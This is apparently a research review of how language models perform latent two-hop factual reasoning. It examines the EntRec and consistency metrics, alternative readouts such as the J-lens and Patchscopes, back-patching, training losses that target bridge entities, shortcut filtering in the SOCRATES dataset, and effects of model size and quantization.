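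A version of this method for two-hop prompts would compare the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" with the one at the end of "Stevie Wonder", using other singers as the competing names. It would avoid the first-token problem and wouldn't depend on the output matrix.

### What each readout would repair

The methods repair different faults of EntRec, and each has a cost:

| Readout | Fault it repairs | What can still go wrong |
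|---|---|---|
| J-lens | Drift between layers | It reads one token at a time and misses words with many senses |
| Trained linear probe | Drift between layers | It needs labelled examples and may find facts the model isn't using |
| Entity Lens | Names with the same first token | The model may work out the name during the second run |
| Similarity to the name's own state | Drift and shared first tokens | Related names may score almost as well |

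The simplest fix would be to use the J-lens in the EntRec formula and repeat the substitution tests on TwoHopFact. This requires one extra matrix per layer and no labelled examples. If the relative frequency rose mainly in the middle layers, drift probably hid recall that happened early enough for the second hop to use. If it rose more for the 7B model than for the 70B model, part of the reported growth in first-hop recall with model size would be due to the logit lens suiting the larger model better.

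## Does raising the recall score make the second hop use the entity?

To test the second hop, Yang and colleagues push the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" in the direction that raises EntRec fastest. This push makes the model more likely to write "Stevie". The test works only if the push also makes the state more useful for looking up Stevie Wonder's mother, which may not be true.

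If we leave out the normalisation step, the direction is:

∇EntRec = w_Stevie − Σ p_i w_i

Here w_i is the output matrix's column for token i, and p_i is the probability that the logit lens gives to that token. The push moves the state towards the column for "Stevie" and away from the columns of tokens that currently have high probability under the lens. But the model applies the output matrix only after the last layer. Later tokens get information about the singer through attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, and each layer has its own weights that determine what moves. A transformer's design doesn't require those weights to respond to the same direction as the output matrix.

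A hidden state can therefore hold an entity in two forms. It holds the entity in *output form* if it leads the model to write the entity's name next, and in *input form* if later layers treat it as they would if the name were in the text. One state can do both. The appositive check on EntRec tested only the output form, since it measured whether the push made "Stevie" more likely after a comma. Zahedi and colleagues found that, in Gemma, logit-lens directions were better for setting what the model outputs at a token, while J-lens directions were better for changing the information that later tokens use.

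### Copying later states into earlier layers

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers at which each hop happens. They tested six models, including LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, on prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". For each model, they removed prompts that it could still answer without the song or without the word "performer". They then compared prompts that the model answered correctly with prompts that it got wrong despite answering correctly when asked for each fact separately.

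Biran and colleagues decoded the bridge entity with Patchscopes, a method that takes a hidden state from one prompt and inserts it while the model processes a second prompt. The second prompt describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung in turn and ends with "x". If the hidden state at the end of "the performer of Imagine" represents John Lennon, substituting it for the hidden state of "x" should make the model name and describe him. They inserted the state at each layer in turn and sampled three continuations each time. They counted a success if at least one continuation was about the bridge entity.

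By this standard, they found the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and whether it answered correctly. In LLaMA-2 7B, the rate was 56% for correct answers and 41% for incorrect ones, and the entity first appeared at about layer 9 of 32 on average. EntRec peaked much later in the same model, at layer 31 with entity substitution and layer 20 with relation substitution.

The two forms could explain this difference. In LLaMA-2 13B, successful decodings used states from either early or late layers. The late states worked almost only when inserted after the final layer, where Patchscopes becomes nearly the same as the logit lens, so they may hold the entity mainly in output form. If so, the late peak in EntRec shows when the model could write the name, and the model may have completed the first hop much earlier.

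However, Patchscopes has the same weakness as the Entity Lens, because the model may complete the recall during the second run. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to questions that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, answered correctly. At the end of the first entity's name in two-hop questions, the final answer could be decoded at layer 3.8 on average, slightly before the bridge entity at layer 4.4. GPT-J is unlikely to have finished both hops within four layers, so some of these answers probably came from the second run or lucky guesses. At the end of the question, where the model has to respond, the answer first appeared at layer 8.4. This fits the expected order for two hops, though that order often did not hold for four.

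Biran and colleagues then tried to repair the failures by *back-patching*. They recorded a hidden state at one layer, ran the same prompt again, and put the state into the same position at an earlier layer. This gives the model another chance to process the state with layers it has already passed. The best-known result is that back-patching could correct up to 66% of failures:

| Model | State copied at the end of the mention | State copied at the end of the prompt |
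|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

The team concludes that models sometimes "hop too late", identifying John Lennon only after the layers that hold the fact about his wife. Sending the state back lets the model use those layers.

These rates are upper limits, because a failure counts as corrected if any pair of layers produces the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs and one with 80 layers has 3,160, so larger models get more attempts, and some corrections may be luck. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, because only some pairs work and nobody knows in advance which ones. *Back Attention* (2025) builds the idea into the model by letting lower layers use hidden states from higher ones.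 This improved accuracy in four pretrained models on five datasets.

Back-patching does not show that a high EntRec helps the second hop. At the end of the mention in LLaMA-2 13B, it worked best with states from the lower layers, well below the layers where EntRec peaks. It also can't show whether the second hop fails because the entity is recalled too late or because it is represented in the wrong form, since rerunning a state through earlier layers gives the model more time and may also change the state's form.

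### Training a model to show the bridge entity

If the problem is that models don't recall the bridge entity clearly enough, training them to do so should help. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* describes an attempt to do this with Llama 3 8B. The team trained the model on pairs of invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of these pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" For another 243 pairs, it included only the separate facts, and the team used the two-hop questions as the test.

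The team added an *auxiliary loss*, an extra quantity for training to reduce, to the layer-10 state at the end of the descriptive mention. The first version, the logit-lens loss, was the negative of EntRec, so reducing it raised the recall score. Every bridge entity had a single-token name, so the first-token problem did not arise. The second version pulled the state towards the name's *input embedding*, the vector the model starts from when the name appears in the text.

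Neither version raised accuracy above chance on two-hop questions answered without written reasoning. The auxiliary losses reached their targets on the training questions, so the model had learned to show those bridge entities, but it did not learn to show new ones. On the test questions, the logit-lens loss stayed near 10, which means the model gave the right name a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Because training did not raise the recall score on the test questions, we can't tell from this experiment whether a higher score would have helped.

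According to the study, the losses might also fail because they reward the model for showing the bridge entity but not for using it. A model could satisfy them with a name that no later layer uses.

A separate experiment suggests that bad timing alone doesn't explain the failure either. The team taught the first facts using only layers 0 to 12 and the second facts using only layers 12 to 24, so that the model would store them in the right order, but accuracy stayed near chance. This evidence is only moderate because training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts.

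The study instead suggests that the two hops need different forms of the bridge entity. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, but it starts from "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. A two-hop question requires the model to use the output of the first lookup as the input to the second, which ordinary training on single facts never requires.

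Experiments on small transformers support the idea. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that these models failed on new two-hop combinations until the training data included examples that mapped each bridge entity to itself. These examples connect the entity as an output with the same entity as an input. The paper considers this connection trivial for well-trained large models, so it may be missing only in small ones.

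*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* finds a related problem in the upper layers of an eight-layer model. The lower layers built the bridge entity correctly, but the model still failed if it had seen the second fact only on its own and never in a two-hop question. With a single fact, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only converted it into a word, so the upper layers had not been trained to combine a bridge entity with a relation. Further training on that task, with hidden states as inputs, substantially improved accuracy. A model may therefore still fail with a bridge entity in the right form if its later layers lack the fact or can't apply it.

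### Teaching a fact in its input form

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tests the two forms more directly by changing facts in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One changed fact is that gelato originated in Portugal. A model trained on this can repeat it, but still answers "Rome" when asked for the capital of the country where gelato originated. Another error is to answer with the bridge entity itself. After learning that the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia, a model gave her country's official language as "Latvia".

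Shi first looked for the layers at which the second hop draws on the bridge entity. To insert Portugal, for example, Shi ran the model on the sentence "This is about Portugal", saved the hidden state at "Portugal", and put it at the end of "the country where gelato originated" in the two-hop prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, inserting the state at layers 2 to 10 with true facts raised accuracy from 0.06 to as much as 0.20, compared with 0.34 when the prompt named the entity. Inserting it at late layers did not help. Blocking later tokens from drawing on the mention had almost no effect from layer 24 onwards, so the second hop seems to have finished using the mention by then.

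Shi then added a loss that makes the end of the mention resemble the saved state:

reading loss = ‖h − e‖² ÷ ‖e‖²

Here h is the state at the end of the mention in the model being trained, and e is the original model's state for "Portugal" at the same layer. The division makes the loss a relative distance, which is 0 when the two states are identical. A similar term keeps the states for other mentions of the same kind unchanged, so that the state for pizza doesn't also move toward "Portugal". Both terms have a weight of 3 relative to the ordinary training loss. The method uses no two-hop questions in training.

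The main test has 213 two-hop questions in which the model has just learned the first fact and has to combine it with a second fact from its original training. The table compares different targets for the state at the end of the mention:

| Target during training | Accuracy (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|
| The model's own state for the entity's name | 0.71, 0.62, 0.63 |
| A state from which the model is about to repeat the name | 0.67, 0.50, 0.49 |
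| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 |
| A high logit-lens probability for the name | 0.29, 0.26, 0.30 |
| The name's input embedding | 0.25 to 0.27 |
| The name's output embedding | 0.22 to 0.23 |
| The model's state for an unrelated entity | 0.15 to 0.23 |

With their original facts, the untrained models correctly answered 0.54, 0.51 and 0.52 of the corresponding questions, so the models combined the new facts more often than the old ones when training had put the bridge entity in input form. The scoring was lenient because it accepted the right answer anywhere in a short output and on either of two wordings. A stricter rule rejected outputs that also named the bridge entity or the old answer. Under that rule, the new facts scored 0.50, 0.45 and 0.53, still above the original facts at 0.35, 0.30 and 0.37.

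The output embedding is the output matrix's column for the name, so its poor result is some evidence against pushing along the gradient of EntRec, but it is indirect because the two interventions differ. Yang and colleagues move a hidden state very slightly, while Shi's loss pulls the whole state towards a single column of the output matrix, which is unlike any state the model would normally produce at that layer. An accuracy below that of ordinary fine-tuning may partly reflect this damage to the hidden state.

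The logit-lens row is a fairer comparison because its loss only requires the name to become likely and doesn't constrain the rest of the state. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* used the same loss, but here Shi applied it to mentions of the very facts in the test. It made no useful difference. That may be because Shi applied it at the layer where the second hop finishes using the mention (layer 24 in Qwen2.5-7B), so training could have made the name visible there without changing the earlier layers. The loss for the entity's own state worked at the same layer because it also changed the layers below.

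The output form sometimes helps. In an experiment with an invented relation and the smaller Qwen3-4B, the logit-lens loss raised accuracy from 0.47 to 0.57, while matching the entity's own state raised it to 0.82. The second row of the table also shows that a state can lead the model to write a name and still work well in the second hop. The second hop seems to work when later layers can use the state as the entity, whether or not the state also produces the name.

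Shi also changed the bridge state alone, without further training. After ordinary fine-tuning and several other training methods, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the fill-in-the-blank form of the questions was 0.21 to 0.28. Replacing one hidden state at the end of the mention with the model's own state for the new entity raised this to 0.54 or 0.55. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 0.20. This is stronger evidence than the training results because the replacement doesn't change the model's weights or the rest of the prompt. It shows that the model could perform many of the second hops once it had a usable bridge entity.

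The same pattern held across training methods. At each layer where the second hop uses the mention, Shi checked whether the bridge state was closer to the original model's state for the new entity or the old one. Across 18 ways of training Qwen2.5-7B, the share of layers where the bridge state was closer to the new entity's state correlated with two-hop accuracy (r = 0.95).

Shi repeated the comparison on questions from the earlier study, which link an invented person to a real entity that the model already knows about. Llama-3-8B answered 17% of them correctly after ordinary fine-tuning, 22% after training with the better version of the logit-lens loss, and 49% after training to match the entity's own state. When the question named the real entity, the model answered 67% correctly. The logit-lens loss thus achieved little of the possible improvement, even though training had applied it to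 every fact in the test.

### Facts the model already knew

Newly taught facts may be a special case. Shi taught each changed fact with one sentence and six paraphrases, while facts from a model's original training appear in many contexts. LLaMA-2's second-hop result concerns facts from original training, so Shi's smaller set of experiments on existing knowledge is more relevant to it.

One experiment uses 1,302 works whose authors Qwen2.5-7B can name. At the end of "[work] was written by", the logit lens ranked the author among the ten most likely tokens for 78% of the works. At the end of the title in "The person who wrote [work] died in", it did so for at most one work (0.1%) at any layer from 8 to 26.

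Shi takes this as a sign that the model stores its knowledge as an answer to write. But the author's name comes next only in the first prompt. In the second, "died" comes next, so the lens could miss the author even if the model had recalled him perfectly, and the result doesn't show what else the state contains.

Replacing that state is more informative. When Shi replaced the state at the end of the title with the model's own state for the author, at layer 8, accuracy on 758 two-hop questions rose from 0.27 to 0.39. On the original versions of the 213 questions, the same kind of replacement raised accuracy in the three unmodified models from 0.51 to 0.68, from 0.43 to 0.57, and from 0.45 to 0.58. The second hop therefore works better from the state for the entity's name than from the usual state at the end of a mention.

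Some of these gains may come from correcting the first hop rather than from a better form, because the inserted state supplies the right author even when the model failed to identify him from the title in the two-hop prompt. The model still answered many questions wrong after the replacement, perhaps because it didn't know the second fact or couldn't apply it at that point.

### How EntRec can rise when the name stays hidden

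Shi's finding that the lens almost never shows the author is compatible with the first-hop result for LLaMA-2, where EntRec rose on up to 78% of prompts. Shi counts a success only when the name is among the ten most likely tokens, while the first-hop test counts any rise in EntRec.

Suppose "Stevie" is the 9,000th most likely token after "the singer of 'Thriller'" and the 3,000th after "the singer of 'Superstition'". If this happened on every prompt, the relative frequency would normally be 1.0 and Shi's rate would be 0%.

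The models and prompts also differ, so the figures needn't match. Still, Shi's result suggests that the rises in EntRec are mostly changes in a weak signal.

In small models trained on symbols, by contrast, the logit lens can show the bridge entity clearly. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, a single fact is an entity, a relation and the answer, in that order, and a two-hop question adds a second relation after the first. Training on single facts therefore teaches the model to output the bridge entity right after the first relation, which is where the lens is applied.

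### Could the push explain the flat second hop?

A push in the wrong direction could hide growth in the second hop. Suppose that at some layer the direction that raises consistency fastest is a mixture of two perpendicular directions of length 1, d_in for Stevie Wonder's input form and d_out for his output form:

∇CnstScore = a · d_in + b · d_out

Pushing along d_out gives a slope of b, whatever the value of a. If a larger model used the input form three times as strongly, a would triple but the test result would not change. The real gradient of EntRec is probably not exactly perpendicular to the input form, but the closer it is to perpendicular, the less the test can detect the model's use of that form.

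The second-hop results peaked at different depths, which adds to the problem and was already a reason to doubt the comparison between model sizes. The LLaMA-2 7B result peaked at layer 30, but if LLaMA-2 resembles Qwen2.5-7B, the second hop has finished using the mention before that layer. The 70B result peaked halfway through the model, where the logit-lens direction is probably further from the right one.

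None of this shows that the second hop improved in larger models. The frequencies were above 0.5, so the push did have some of the expected effect, and a poor direction could hide a decline as easily as an improvement. A poor direction would explain the flat line only if it were poor enough in the larger models to cancel any improvement, and nobody has measured that in LLaMA-2.

Results on other models only hint at the effect of model size. Between the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, accuracy on Shi's 213 questions rose from 0.54 to 0.61 with the original facts, and from 0.71 to 0.78 with new facts taught in input form. The larger model may just know more of the second facts, so these gains don't isolate the second hop.

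Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) compared more model sizes in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*. They taught six models new biomedical and academic facts and then copied hidden states between layers, as in back-patching but in both directions. Copying between the most effective layers multiplied two-hop accuracy by 2.2 to 6.2, a larger gain than generic disturbances of the same states produced. On the biomedical questions, accuracy after copying rose with size in the Llama models (0.32, 0.40 and 0.46 at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) but not steadily in the Qwen2.5 models (0.44, 0.54 and 0.50 at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion). The experiment also moves the state of the first entity, the counterpart of "Superstition", so it doesn't separate the effects on the two hops.

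The push probably makes Yang and colleagues' test less sensitive to the second hop, which is a serious alternative to their suggestion of a limit in transformers or their training. The best evidence for this alternative is Shi's study, a single-author preprint that deals mostly with fine-tuned facts and does not include LLaMA-2. No study appears to have repeated the consistency test across model sizes with a better direction, such as from the state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" towards the model's own state for "Stevie Wonder". The second hop might be flat across model sizes in that test too.

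## Do later models show the same pattern, and does it survive without shortcuts?

A better direction would make the consistency test more sensitive, but a model could still give the same answer to a two-hop prompt and its one-hop version without using the bridge entity. It could guess from the relation, link the first entity directly to the answer or copy the answer from the prompt.

A model can answer the prompt about the birthplace of Somalia's president by copying "Somalia". The one-hop version names the president, so a model that knows where he was born will give the same answer. The two outputs then match closely, even if the model never worked out who the president was.

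The gradient test doesn't count this agreement alone as a second hop. If the model copies "Somalia" and ignores the president, the push has little direct effect, and the sign of the slope depends mostly on side effects such as a change in confidence. Shortcuts should therefore move the relative frequency towards 0.5 more often than they produce a result that looks like a second hop.

Shortcuts could help explain the flat result in LLaMA-2. If larger models had memorised more direct links, they would rely on the bridge entity for fewer answers, and the test could miss an improvement in their ability to use it. Checking this explanation requires knowing how often models of each size take shortcuts.

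### How often LLaMA-2 takes a shortcut

In *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, Yiran Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to separate shortcuts from latent reasoning in eight models, including LLaMA-2 7B and 13B. (Yiran Yang did not work on the original LLaMA-2 study.) They counted an answer as a shortcut if the model could still give it when they reworded the question or hid the first entity or one of the relations. They counted it as latent reasoning if they found no shortcut, the question had a single answer, and the model went through the bridge entity when it wrote out its reasoning.

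The last column below is the latent share of the questions that got either label. It is a calculation from the team's counts.

| Model | Shortcut | Latent reasoning | Latent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 1,878 | 328 | 15% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 2,246 | 543 | 19% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 574 | 87 | 13% |
| Pythia 12B | 686 | 102 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.3B | 1,104 | 213 | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 1,725 | 357 | 17% |
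| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 1,758 | 462 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 1,930 | 523 | 21% |

Shortcuts were far more common in every model, but their share did not grow with size, and it fell slightly in LLaMA-2 and the DeepSeek models. This is evidence against the idea that more shortcuts in larger models hid a stronger second hop, although the comparison does not include LLaMA-2 70B. The labels may also favour larger models, because a model that is better at writing out its reasoning is more likely to mention the bridge entity. More than half of the 4,728 questions for LLaMA-2 7B got neither label.

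### The attribute rate ratio

Yiran Yang and colleagues then looked for a way to distinguish the two groups using hidden states. They applied the logit lens at the last token of the first entity's name and took the 1,000 most likely tokens. For Machu Picchu, which is in Peru, these tokens included "Peru". For the Eiffel Tower, their listed examples include "Seine" and "Lyon" but not "France".

The *attribute rate* of an entity is the share of these tokens that also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about it, after the removal of common words and word fragments. The *attribute rate ratio* compares the bridge entity with the answer:

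ARR = log(attribute rate of the bridge entity ÷ attribute rate of the answer)

A positive log ratio of the bridge entity's rate to the answer's rate counts as latent reasoning, and zero or less counts as a shortcut. In LLaMA-2 7B, the bridge entity's average rate was 58% on the latent questions and 5% on the shortcut questions, while the answer's average rate was similar in both groups (38% and 35%). With natural logarithms, these averages give log ratios of about 0.42 for the latent questions and −1.95 for the shortcut questions.

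The ratio classified 88% of the latent questions and 90% of the shortcut questions correctly. Because shortcuts are so common, a positive ratio is weaker evidence than these figures suggest. It would correctly flag about 288 of the 328 latent questions, but it would also flag about 182 of the 1,878 shortcuts, so only 61% of the flagged questions would be latent. The accuracy also depends on the labels, which come from the team's own criteria, and the team acknowledges that its validation is indirect.

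In one of its checks, the team fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on text in which first entities and answers appeared together, to encourage shortcuts. On the latent questions, the bridge entity's attribute rate fell from 58% to 27%, while the answer's rate barely changed. A model that learns to skip the bridge entity therefore seems to represent it less clearly. If EntRec behaves the same way, it should be higher on prompts where the model uses the bridge entity, and so measure more than loose association. It might not, because the attribute rate counts any related word, while EntRec uses only the first token of the entity's name.

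The results are less encouraging for CnstScore. The hidden state at the first entity contains words related to the answer whichever route the model takes. Changing the hidden state at or near that token may strengthen those words directly, which could make the two outputs more alike without any later lookup.

The team also tested whether LLaMA-2 needs the bridge information. On the latent questions, they lowered the logits of words related to the bridge entity, slightly raised those of words related to the first entity, and converted the result back into a hidden state. This substantially reduced the probability of the final answer, which is evidence that LLaMA-2 itself performs a second hop. The 13B model was less affected than the 7B model. It may depend less on the bridge entity or hold the same information in a form that this edit doesn't remove.

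### A direct link the model never saw

*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* shows that at least a very simple model can have a direct link between "Superstition" and "Lula" even if the two never appeared together in its training text. The paper studies a one-layer transformer that gives every token equal attention. The model has a row of scores for each input token and adds the rows to get its output, so it can't work out a bridge entity first and then use it.

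This model could still answer new two-hop questions after training on single facts and on examples that map each bridge entity to itself. The table shows how, using invented scores and one token per phrase.

| Part of the prompt | Stevie Wonder | Another singer | Lula | The other singer's mother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Superstition" | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "the singer of" | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| "the mother of" | −4 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
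| Sum | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

Lula scores highest because the row for "Superstition" adds one point to her score. No training example paired the song with Lula. The model learned that Stevie Wonder's row should raise the scores of both Stevie Wonder and Lula, and that the song's row should raise Stevie Wonder's score. Training tends to give related rows similar patterns, so the song's row also came to raise Lula's score somewhat.

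This toy model would pass both first-hop tests. If these four names were the whole vocabulary, the model would give Stevie Wonder a probability of about 9% with the true mention. Replacing the song with the other singer's song would reduce that to 0.4%, and removing "the singer of" would reduce it to 0.2%. EntRec would therefore be higher with the true mention than with either the entity or the relation substitution, even though the model never takes a separate first step.

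Such links have limits. The small models in the study answered nearly all new combinations correctly with one first-hop relation, but their accuracy fell steadily as the number of relations grew to nine. Language models deal with far more than nine. Stronger regularisation, which pushes training towards simpler solutions, restored much of the accuracy in a small GPT-2. It also made the model's state for a first entity and relation more similar to its state for the bridge entity, and this looks more like real composition.

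The paper also fine-tuned pretrained language models on single facts from TwoHopFact, then left the first relation out of the prompt, as in "the novel Ubik was born in the city of". When fine-tuning corrected a two-hop answer, the probability of that answer also rose on the shortened prompt. The paper takes this as evidence of a direct link between the first entity and the answer. But because a novel can't be born in a city, the model may have interpreted the shortened prompt as referring to the author and completed both hops there too.

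### When the answer appears before the bridge entity

If a model reasons in two hops, the bridge entity should appear before the answer. In the eight-layer model from *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, this happened only after some training. While the model was still memorising its two-hop training examples, the answer was already likely but the bridge entity was not yet clear. Once the model could handle new combinations, the bridge entity was clear by layer 5 and the answer began to emerge at layer 6.

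The finished model also relied on this order. When the team blocked information from flowing from the bridge entity's position to the end of the prompt in layers 6 to 8, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. Blocking it only in lower layers made almost no difference.

In this model, a correct answer with a low EntRec was a sign of memorisation. The same combination would be harder to interpret in LLaMA-2, because the logit lens is more likely to miss a recalled bridge entity there than in a small model trained on symbols.

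Liu and colleagues found that the answer can become readable at an earlier layer than the bridge entity in larger pretrained models, but only on longer questions. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the end of the question at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the first entity's name at layer 5.6. They call this *layer-order inversion*. They report no inversion on two-hop questions, where the bridge entity became readable at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1. The finding is therefore not direct evidence that models skip the bridge entity on prompts like those in TwoHopFact.

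In another experiment, more relevant to the two scores, they disturbed hidden states at different positions and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers at the last few tokens of the question mattered more than disturbing the first entity. The same disturbance mattered much less in Llama 3 8B. GPT-J, the weaker model, seems to get part of its answer from a quick association at the end of the question.

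EntRec can't detect this association because it is measured only at the end of the descriptive mention, and information in a transformer doesn't flow back to earlier tokens. The association still affects the output, so it can make the two-hop and one-hop outputs agree. Raw CnstScores could therefore be misleadingly high in weaker models. The gradient test is less exposed to this problem because it measures the effect of changing the hidden state at the mention.

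### Filtering out the shortcuts

The five researchers who proposed the two scores later built SOCRATES, a dataset that makes shortcuts much harder. Its main measure uses the model's answers rather than its hidden states. Yang and colleagues first chose kinds of facts that people rarely mention together. For example, they left out facts linking a novel to the creator of its main character, because a text about the novel is likely to name that person. They also left out cases where another relation gives the same answer, such as the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, because the United States is also the country where she was born.

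This produced about 100,000 test cases. The team then searched 4.8 billion documents from six public collections of training text and removed every case where the first entity and the answer appeared in the same document, which left 7,232 cases.

The team applied two more filters to each model's correct answers. If the model gave the same answer when the question said only "the person" instead of naming someone, the team excluded the case as a possible guess. It also excluded answers where the model listed several candidates or wrote out the bridge entity first. The final measure is *latent composability*:

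latent composability = (both single facts right, two-hop answer right) ÷ (both single facts right)

This is 1 minus the compositionality gap, calculated after the exclusions. The exclusions probably make it too low, because they remove only correct answers. Suppose a model knows both facts for 100 two-hop questions and answers 20 of the questions correctly. If it could have guessed 10 of those answers, excluding them lowers the result from 20% to 11% (10 ÷ 90). Some of those 10 answers may still have come from reasoning, and wrong answers to questions that are just as easy to guess stay in the count.

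Even so, filtering clearly matters, since latent composability was about three times as high on a comparison set the team built with almost the same mix of questions but no protections against shortcuts. The team also checked the celebrity questions that Press and colleagues used to measure the gap in GPT-3. In 85% of these, the first entity and the answer appeared together in at least one document in a single public training collection. This doesn't show that GPT-3 used these co-occurrences as shortcuts, but its true gap may have been larger than reported.

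### Countries and years

The best of the 41 models, all from 2024 or earlier, had low latent composability overall, at 8.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 7.6% for GPT-4o. But the results varied greatly with the type of bridge entity. The two models reached 82.6% and 84.5% when the bridge was a country, as in "The country where [university] is in has the national anthem named", but only 6.7% and 5.7% when it was a year.

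The overall figure is low mainly because 96% of SOCRATES questions have a year as the bridge entity. One type, which asks for the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year someone was born, makes up 62% of the dataset. Only 166 questions have a country as the bridge, because the search for shared documents removed most of the others. The 80% figures are therefore based on few questions, but the difference between 6% and 80% is far too large to be chance. Composability on some types of question also remained high when the team used Google Search to check for shared pages across the web.

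Yang and colleagues suggest that models may handle countries well because country facts appear together, or already combined, more often in training data. Another possible reason is that a country is a common topic with many facts about it, while a year is mostly a label, so a model may rarely have to treat "1984" as the subject of a question.

The difference seems to begin at the first hop. Using Patchscopes on Mistral 7B, the team could read the bridge entity from the end of the descriptive mention more often for countries than for years, although the model had learned both facts in each case. Patchscopes may work better for countries, but if the result is right, many of the failures on years happen before the second hop begins.

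The same contrast could affect the LLaMA-2 results. If a dataset's mix of bridge entities can change the result more than tenfold, we can't infer much about any one type of prompt from an average over 52 types.

### Composition without shared text

The strongest evidence against memorised links comes from OLMo 7B, whose full training text is public. The team could therefore confirm that the first entity and the answer never appeared together in any sequence used to train the model. They tested 557 versions of the model saved at different points in training.

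In 110 cases, the model gave both facts correctly at some point and its answers never appeared to be guesses. In 13 of these, it also answered the two-hop question correctly at some point. In 12 of those 13, it learned the single facts before the two-hop answer, which is the expected order if it was combining the facts.

This is good evidence that a 7-billion-parameter model can sometimes combine facts it has only seen separately, but it did so in only 12% of cases, even with hundreds of chances at each. The result also doesn't show that the model took two steps in order. The one-layer model above could answer new combinations through a direct link that no search of the training text would have revealed.

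### Does composition improve with size?

Yang and colleagues compared models only on questions for which every model had learned both facts. This avoids a problem in the LLaMA-2 study, where the first hop may have grown stronger with model size just because larger models had learned more facts.

Larger models did better in every family compared, but not by much. GPT-4o got 118 more of the shared questions right than GPT-4o mini (6.7 percentage points), and Gemini 1.5 Pro got 31 more right than Gemini 1.5 Flash (2.4 points). Larger models also did better among Mistral models from 12 to 123 billion parameters and between the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

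Performance improved much more with model size when models wrote out their reasoning. With written reasoning, GPT-4o combined 92.8% of the facts it knew, compared with 7.6% without it, and its results varied much less between countries and years. Once the model has written "1984", it can recall the prizewinner as it would for a one-hop question. The model therefore knows the second fact, but it either can't recall the year without writing it or can't use a year that appears only in a hidden state.

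These results are compatible with the LLaMA-2 pattern but don't confirm it. Composition would improve slowly with size, as it did here, if recall improved and use did not, but also if both hops improved a little. None of the 41 models was a LLaMA-2 model, and the size comparison used the models' answers instead of the recall and use scores.

### The two scores on newer models

Wang and colleagues did use both scores on newer models, in their study of quantization. They report that quantization reduced first-hop accuracy by up to 30.08% and second-hop accuracy by 4.25% on average. Both figures come from one-hop questions, so they don't measure what the model does during a two-hop prompt. "First hop" here means naming Stevie Wonder when asked who sang "Superstition", and "second hop" means naming his mother when the prompt names him.

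The table gives some of their accuracy figures in percent. AWQ, GPTQ and BitsAndBytes are three methods of quantization.

| Model | First fact | Second fact | Two-hop question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, full precision | 25.03 | 39.07 | 20.61 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, full precision | 35.23 | 40.45 | 24.72 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AWQ | 24.69 | 35.61 | 21.80 |
| Llama3-8B, full precision | 7.79 | 21.39 | 4.45 |
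| Llama3-8B, BitsAndBytes 4-bit | 4.94 | 27.44 | 3.14 |
| Llama3-8B, GPTQ 8-bit | 23.62 | 40.73 | 20.94 |

The 30% seems to be the relative fall for Qwen2.5-14B with AWQ, from 35.23 to 24.69, or about 10.5 percentage points. Llama3-8B had a larger fall, losing 37% of its first-hop accuracy with 4-bit BitsAndBytes. The 4.25% average is hard to reproduce. Across the two Qwen models, second-hop accuracy fell by less than 1% on average, and in Llama3-8B it rose with three of the four methods.

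The Llama3-8B results are also strange because the GPTQ version answered almost five times as many two-hop questions correctly as the original, although compression normally removes information. On a separate test of single facts, the same method lowered accuracy from 77.62% to 71.39%. The improvement on TwoHopFact may therefore come from how the full-precision model worded its answers, or from some other difference in the setup. The changes in EntRec and CnstScore for this model deserve the same caution.

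In the Qwen models, the size of the score changes varied by layer. BitsAndBytes shifted scores only modestly in the 7B model and had a similar pattern across layers in the 14B model, but the other methods affected the two models differently. This is another reason not to compare raw scores between models.

These results don't test how the pattern changes with model size. Wang and colleagues compare each model with compressed copies of itself and report changes in raw scores, not relative frequencies under substitution or a push. Only the two Qwen models belong to the same family, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

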